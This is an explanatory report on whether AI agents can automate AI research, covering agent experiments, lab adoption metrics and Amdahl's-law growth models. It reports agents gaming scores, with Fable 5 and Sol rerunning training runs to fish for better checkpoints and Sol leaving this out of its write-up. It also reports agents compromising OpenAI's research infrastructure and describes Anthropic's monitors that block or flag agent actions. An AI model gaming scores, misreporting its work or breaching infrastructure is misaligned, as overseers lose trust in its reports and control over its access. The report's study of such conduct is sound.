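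The problem suited the agents unusually well. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also had help choosing what to try. When Wen and colleagues started each agent on a different line of research, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without those assignments, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas.

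The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics version, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues used a dataset less open to such tricks for the main result, then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, the other only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but the test did not show that a method that succeeds in a small test environment also improves a commercial model.

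### Research without a fixed score

A research paper is harder to grade than a benchmark run, so some developers have relied on peer review. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results (Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026). In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

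Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list this result among earlier tests but consider blind review a weak measure of research ability. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Rerunning the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. All three of Sakana's submissions are known, so its result doesn't have that problem, but one success in three at a workshop shows only that the system can sometimes produce a small paper that reviewers like.

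Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. In this test, the first by Kapoor and Narayanan's group, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model expects. The agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for its own use of the model, processors for experiments, and access to the web. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

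The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

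Both agents struggled once their initial ideas ran into difficulty. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tested six approaches to detecting changes in data, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and received plenty, but mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

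Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the original setup had limited the agent. This agent found more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes, and ran out of money in just over two days.

The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. The agents had six days while the original researchers had months, but more time might not have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

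In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique and scored the results automatically. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could search the internet.

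On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but its technique made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing results at similar training times and excluding gains that didn't come from the technique. Even that 15% seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's staff could get from a similar model.

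Both models exaggerated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents do the opposite, giving up attractive claims and reporting honest negative results. A plausible explanation is that their agents had no single score to inflate.

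OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before Epoch AI had finished, and these had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without naming it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several bad results. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method. Knowing the idea was still not enough to reproduce its full benefit, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

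Anthropic's and Epoch AI's agents both had a score to guide them, yet Anthropic's far outperformed people and Epoch AI's fell far behind. The two tests used very different human standards. Wen and colleagues compared Anthropic's agents with two people who had spent a week tuning old methods. Epoch AI compared its agents with SDPO, a successful published invention, and most ideas that fail go unpublished. A typical human attempt to improve post-training probably achieves much less than SDPO, so 15% of SDPO's gain could be closer to an ordinary researcher's result than it sounds. Even so, Epoch AI's test shows that an automatic score doesn't by itself make a research problem easy for agents.

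### How much research needs judgment

There is good evidence for the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended tasks, some of it from researchers not associated with them. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is less evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests over time, and the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI are recent. Owen and Bye think that the latest models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

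Forecasters who expect rapid automation have two replies. One is that AI's *research taste*, the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, may improve like its other skills. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than people which research ideas will succeed. It is easier to train AI systems to make these predictions than to exercise judgment in most fields, because somebody eventually runs the experiment and records the result. A laboratory's private records could be especially valuable for this training because they include unpublished failures.

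Another reason to expect improvement is that the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the flaws that human graders later criticized. If AI can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, a laboratory could reward its agents for writing papers that AI reviewers accept, much as it now rewards them for correct code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they had only bad papers to test the reviewers on, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

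The newest models still lack much of this judgment. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

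The other reply is that AI may not need much taste to speed up AI research. Much progress comes from making training faster, cleaning data and fixing faults, where agents can measure whether a change helped. Clark conceded to a reader of Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing insights that change the direction of a field. But he thinks such insights are relatively rare, and he expects better engineering alone to create faster companies that need fewer people. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.

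Because that share is unknown, rapid progress on measurable tasks is hard to interpret. *Underdetermination at the frontier* describes how two observers can draw opposite conclusions from this progress. An optimist about speed expects each automated task to help automate the next. A sceptic thinks that agents are doing the tasks that were easiest to describe and grade, so fast progress now only means that they will reach the harder ones sooner. Even very high scores on a benchmark made only of easily graded tasks would be consistent with both views.

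## How laboratories adopt their own AI systems

A model that can do research tasks does not speed up research until researchers give it real work. They need access to it, they have to learn when to trust it, and somebody has to check its output. Narayanan and Kapoor describe steps like these for the economy as a whole, but a frontier laboratory has to go through them too. Automating AI R&D is therefore also a case of an unusual kind of firm adopting AI.

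Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell AI and so have a reason to make it look useful. Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers.

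### From a trained model to a changed team

Laboratory staff usually get a new model before customers do. Anthropic's charts of its own work, for example, include separate results for Mythos Preview from a period of internal access. But a research agent also needs permission to run code, start experiments and read internal data, and it can do damage with those permissions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how security concerns interrupted its research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a computing service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, OpenAI confined its new model Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have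 critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The restriction therefore mostly moved work to other models, though processor counts don't measure whether that work was as valuable.

Once researchers have access, they have to decide what to delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The pattern at OpenAI is similar. In January 2026, its researchers used agents mainly to write code. By August, they also used them much more for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level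 planning still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote.

AI use varies widely even within one company. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Differences between jobs must explain part of this gap, since OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. When Anthropic collected comments from its staff, one employee had relied heavily on Claude for about a year and had written no code for five months. This implies a transition of about seven months for someone who was keen to make it.

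Over 250 working days, usage of $600 a day comes to $150,000, and usage of $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. OpenAI pays the cost of running the model rather than the price it charges customers, but heavy use still takes processors away from experiments and customers.

Laboratories still have to check the work their AI systems do. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, so an automated reviewer now checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, which is useful but leaves most of them for other checks to catch.

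Research decisions are harder to hand over than coding. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, that judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would avoid many mistakes but also abandon many good decisions, and it is hard to tell in advance when the model's suggestion is better.

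Teams have started to reorganize around agents. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so people have more choices to make. But one employee said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that each request to Claude is a lost chance to work with another person.

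### Why the friction is lower, and why some remains

An ordinary firm that wants to use AI has to choose a supplier, negotiate a contract and decide which of its data the supplier may see. A laboratory that uses its own model can skip all of this. Its researchers can also report a fault directly to the people who trained the model, or fix it themselves.

Alexander's claim that laboratory staff are very good at using AI also has some support. Anthropic found in its study of coding sessions that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Researchers who direct an agent to do AI research already know the subject.

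Competition gives laboratories another reason to adopt their own systems quickly, because a company that waits a year to use its best model for research could fall behind one that doesn't. Laboratories can also tolerate more failure, since a bad experiment on a small model wastes some computing power, whereas a bad medical decision can injure a patient.

This tolerance ends where a mistake could disrupt a lot of work. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. The incident is good evidence that agents are useful, but it also shows how much work one small change can stop. A large training run can last for months, so the people running it have good reason to check an agent's changes closely.

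Many teams contribute to the same model and have to agree on what goes into it. OpenAI points out that a failure in any part of the research process can hold up all of it. Competition does not always override caution. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training while competing with Anthropic and Google.

### What the adoption figures count

The two companies have published several measures of how much they use their own agents. The main ones all rose quickly.

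| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Less than 1% (February 2026) | About 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organization | Less than 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

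For the code measure, Anthropic counts the lines that staff *merge*, or accept into the production codebase, and calculates the share it can attribute to Claude. It calls the result conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gives a range of 70–90%, but for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that a person mostly wrote.

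None of these counts shows who made the important decisions. A line of code counts the same whether an engineer specified the program in detail and let Claude type it, or described a problem in one sentence and accepted Claude's solution.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) comes closer to measuring who directs the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a grade.

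The grades come from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. Claude had reached this level in about 26% of the work by August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of the work entirely alone.

The rise in the share at AL4 from 1% to 26% in six months may look more sudden than the underlying change. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many kinds of task but people still had to intervene occasionally, a modest improvement could remove the need for intervention in all of them at about the same time, and the share at AL4 would jump. Claude also helped collect and grade the evidence, so the index could overstate its contribution. If that bias stayed constant, it would distort the level more than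 the trend.

OpenAI calculates its figure of 3.1 agent workdays by adding up the time that agents run and converting it into eight-hour days. The figure doesn't measure results, so ten agents that spend a day on a bad idea add ten times as much to it as one agent that spends a day on a good idea. OpenAI also reports that agents succeed more often than they did in January, and says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

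These accounts have some outside support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. In a later summary, METR (2026) wrote that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgment. This matches the companies' reports that people still do most of the planning.

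### Who checks the agents, and where the computing power goes

Anthropic's September report also covers how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) links the concern about oversight to agents increasingly passing work to other agents. AI could gradually move from collaborating with people to making consequential decisions, such as which research to pursue.

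One monitoring system checks actions before agents take them, and can block or change them. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than one billion decisions from August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Humans review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

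AI systems do nearly all the checking, so Anthropic can run many agents without a matching number of human supervisors. The quality of this checking is hard to judge, because a low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do. If monitors miss something serious, a laboratory may have to restrict its agents suddenly, as OpenAI did in July, and this can slow adoption that was easy at first.

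Anthropic recorded how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from July 13 to July 20, 2026. It warns that the split doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. One week is also a short sample, since a large training run could start or end at any time. But Wheatley reports that computing power is easier to verify than most other inputs to research, which would matter if companies agreed to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a few days earlier. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these.

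### Ordinary diffusion under unusual conditions

Much of this fits the normal-technology account. From 2023, Anthropic's engineers had chatbots that could write code, but they had to copy the results into their own files, and Claude's share of merged code stayed in the low single digits. The share rose after the company built a product that could edit files and run programs. The models were also improving, so the product doesn't account for the whole increase, but the delay is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and products. Engineers then moved from typing code to directing Claude and reviewing its code, and review became the bottleneck.

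Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related criticism, calling *When AI builds itself* a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He is right that the adoption figures measure human-directed coding. But the feedback loop can begin while people are still in charge, as long as each model helps them build the next one sooner.

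The speed of adoption is much less ordinary. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic went from almost nothing to more than 80% in about 15 months, while electrification took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics. The comparison is not a fair one, because electricity had to spread through a whole economy and Anthropic is one young company adopting its own product. Still, Anthropic's engineers and OpenAI's support teams changed how they worked within months, and Narayanan considers such changes the slowest part of diffusion.

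Evidence from early 2026 suggests that laboratories' lead in using AI did not come from secretly having much better models than everyone else. All four companies in METR's May report confirmed that the models they shared were their best internal ones at the time, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary. METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best models that developers had publicly documented by May 19. Some documented models, including Mythos Preview, were not on general sale, so laboratories did have an advantage in access. But much of their lead probably came from how they were organized, which supports the general thesis that organizations determine the pace of adoption.

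It also makes the thesis less reassuring. If the delay comes from how a firm is organized, firms that resemble AI laboratories, such as software startups, may be able to move almost as fast. They may not need AI experts, since Anthropic found that people in every major occupation could succeed at coding tasks with Claude. Hospitals and banks face much higher barriers, so the laboratories' experience is weak evidence about them.

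The capability claim depends only on adoption inside the laboratories, where most researchers already use AI every day. If progress there stays slow, the main reason is more likely to be tasks that agents still do badly, the time people need to check the agents' other work, or limited computing power than reluctance to use AI.

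## How unautomated tasks limit the speedup

When AI speeds up most of a research project, the work it can't do still takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the project as a whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts limit how fast the program can finish. The general form of the law is

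S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, s is the *task speedup* (how many times faster those tasks go), and S is the overall speedup.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and the overall speedup, S, is about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so S can't exceed 5. If AI speeds up 95% of the work tenfold, S is about 6.9 and can't exceed 20. Raising the task speedup from ten to a hundred would lift S to about 16.8 in this second case, but only to about 4.8 in the first.

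As the last section described, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. If that work had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, S would have been 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helped with most of the rest. The 26% may also be too low a value for p. Anthropic weights each kind of task by the staff time spent on it, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). A task that Claude has already made quick therefore gets little weight, but p should count the time it used to take.

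Anthropic accepts that Amdahl's law applies to its own organization. It still argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because people could spend most of their time on the few percent of work that sets the direction. If that work is 5% of the original total, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to 20 times. But the speedup would not compound, because progress would approach 20 times its old speed and stay there unless people also got faster at setting the direction or AI took over some of that work.

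### Weak links

In the 100-day project, people's work took 20% of the time before the speedup and 71% after it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described a similar pattern across whole economies in 1967. As farms and factories became far more productive, their share of economic output fell, and the share from activities that improved slowly grew. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

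Aghion and colleagues show how strongly unautomated tasks can limit growth, using a model where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady even as automation approaches completion. The share of tasks done by workers shrinks toward zero, but workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the tasks that machines do have become so cheap. Aghion and colleagues find that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when machines automate research.

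Charles Jones gives the example of a desktop computer in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. It can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links, and argues that the large gains from AI will come only once machines do the vast majority of them.

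How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and extra code is useless without extra ideas about what to code. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential. In between, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. If AI multiplies the output of some tasks by s while the output of the others stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

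G = [(1 − p) + p × s^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where p is now the automated tasks' original share of total cost. When σ is 1/2, this is exactly Amdahl's law. As s becomes infinite, G approaches the ceiling that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use:

G = (1/(1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US economic output. If machines did all software tasks with infinite productivity, the formula gives a gain of only about 2% when σ is 1/2. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines doing half of all paid labour, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, but would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

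These figures describe the whole economy, and a laboratory's tasks could be easier or harder to substitute. For AI research, Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, but allows values from 0 to 0.83. Because this range is so wide, knowing that some tasks are unautomated is little help in estimating how much they will slow research.

### Ways around the remaining work

Jones and Tonetti's ceiling assumes that the output of the unautomated tasks stays fixed. But in a laboratory, researchers who no longer have to write code can help with the work AI still can't do. If everyone can do every task and all of the work was originally human, moving the freed staff to the remaining tasks multiplies the ceiling by a further 1/(1 − p), which gives the limit in Tadepalli's model. The table shows how much research a laboratory could do, compared with before, if AI did its share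 of the work infinitely fast.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 80% automated, staff stay | 80% automated, staff move | 95% automated, staff stay | 95% automated, staff move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

The ceilings of 5 and 20 in the top row are the same as in the 100-day project. Amdahl's law already assumes that people who finish early start on the next project, so objecting to those two figures on the grounds that staff can move counts that movement twice. Moving staff can raise the ceiling further only if the tasks are also partly substitutable.

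The largest numbers in the table are a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve, because it would need enormous task speedups to get near them. If σ is 0.75, 80% of the work is automated and staff are not reassigned, a tenfold task speedup gives an overall gain of about 5.4. A thousandfold task speedup gives about 46, still far below the table's 125.

Moving staff to unautomated tasks works well only when most of them can do those tasks, such as checking results. If the remaining task needs a rare skill, such as judging which research directions will succeed, a hundred reassigned programmers may add little. The limits on working in parallel that Trammell describes would apply to them too.

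A stronger reply is that p, the automated share of the work, will rise as models improve. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup doubles every time the remaining human share halves. Raising p from 95% to 97.5% therefore raises the maximum from 20 times to 40 times, while raising it from 80% to 82.5% raises the maximum only from 5 times to about 5.7 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with modest results, then speed up sharply as it automates the last few percent.

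History supports the idea that automating new tasks matters more than improving at tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated. The loss also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

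But p can stop rising. If people always have to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times, however good AI becomes at the rest. Automation can also create new work for people. If a laboratory automates 95% of a project but people need a further 5% of the original time to check what the agents did, the limit falls from 20 to 10. Code review, one form of such checking, had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Laboratories can automate the checking too, but only as far as they trust AI to do it.

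A laboratory could also change its methods to need less of whatever is scarce. Suppose an experienced researcher chooses ideas that work one time in five, and an AI system chooses ideas that work one time in fifty. The AI system can match the researcher by testing ten times as many. This works when each test takes little compute and a computer can score it, as with small changes that make training faster, but not when each test is a large training run or a person has to judge the result.

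*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, cites a related answer from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory could keep spending 100 days on a project, 20 of them on human work, and use the other 80 to run ten times as many experiments. The same work would have taken 20 + 800 = 820 days at the old speed, so the gain is 8.2 times instead of 3.6. That gain is real only if the additional experiments are as valuable as the original ones. If the first few experiments answer the question, the laboratory would do better to stop early.

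### Acceleration without full automation

The argument that p will rise doesn't show how fast it has to rise. Tadepalli answers this with a model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. Better technology raises both *capability*, the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The model holds fixed the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI researchers.

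In the model, a 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% and raises the research labour that the computers supply by η%. With λ and β as in the growth equation described earlier, progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

r_E = λη/β

If λ and β are equal, the second condition requires each doubling of the technology to more than double the supply of AI research labour. The first condition requires each doubling to cut the human-only share by more than half if σ is 0, but a cut of about 24% is enough if σ is 0.61. Some tasks can therefore stay unautomated forever without stopping the acceleration, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

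Making AI more efficient can't replace automating more tasks, or vice versa. Human work becomes the bottleneck if AI takes over new tasks too slowly, even as it gets more efficient, as in the Baumol effect. If AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the laboratory spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, the second only narrowly, but the ranges are wide (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from such ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that a laboratory is more likely to run short of AI labour than of tasks that AI can do.

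That conclusion depends on a generous measure of capability. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and no longer ones. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But METR chose those tasks to test models, and a laboratory may have a larger share of long tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only about 30%.

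How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to whether it will become a weak link. Choosing between two research directions may take an expert an hour, while a routine software project takes weeks. Agents may still do better at the project, as the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues suggest. If agents' judgment improves more slowly than their time horizons grow, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

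*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies incomplete automation across several fields. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

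Fields that can't sustain acceleration alone can do so together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises that field's pace of improvement by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. If only software improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, so their percentage growth rates rise. When the effects differ between fields, researchers put them into a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, is above 1.

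In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces infinite growth within six years. That case leaves no unautomated tasks in software research, so it doesn't answer the objection from Amdahl's law. But they also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, which does answer the objection. Chan and colleagues rely on this second result when they argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an intelligence explosion. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

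The result supports a rapid advance inside one laboratory less strongly than it supports explosive growth in general. Part of the feedback in the model comes from hardware and from a richer economy that funds more research. Both are slower than software and depend on the outside world, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays.

### How near current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether feedback is already strong enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they define as AI systems speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. This doesn't require AI to do all of the research. Even full automation wouldn't guarantee it, because of the diminishing returns described earlier.

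Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last quantity at 6.5, so each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points more than double the laboratory's research effort. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research at least 15% more productive.

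To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of 3.7 Sonnet and, based on estimates by Anthropic's staff, that it had made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

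Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that people's productivity rises faster than total research output, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Both are reasons to think the true return is below 9%. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If productivity grew by only 30% over the first eight points, it would have to grow by about 15% per point over the last eight to reach fourfold, which is right at the threshold.

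The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that figure instead of tripling would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher. So the calculation doesn't show which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

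In a 2026 research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the possible bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Crossing it might still produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each algorithm uses half of the computing power, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing power needed. Here Amdahl's law applies to the system that researchers are improving rather than to their own work. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress would then slow unless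 AI also learned to improve the other parts.

The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving much faster at easily checked work, such as optimizing algorithms, than at open-ended work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow acceleration would confirm the capability claim for some of AI's abilities, while those that matter most to the rest of the economy would improve at closer to their present pace. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far less data, which could quickly make progress broader.

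## Experiments, computing power and time as limits

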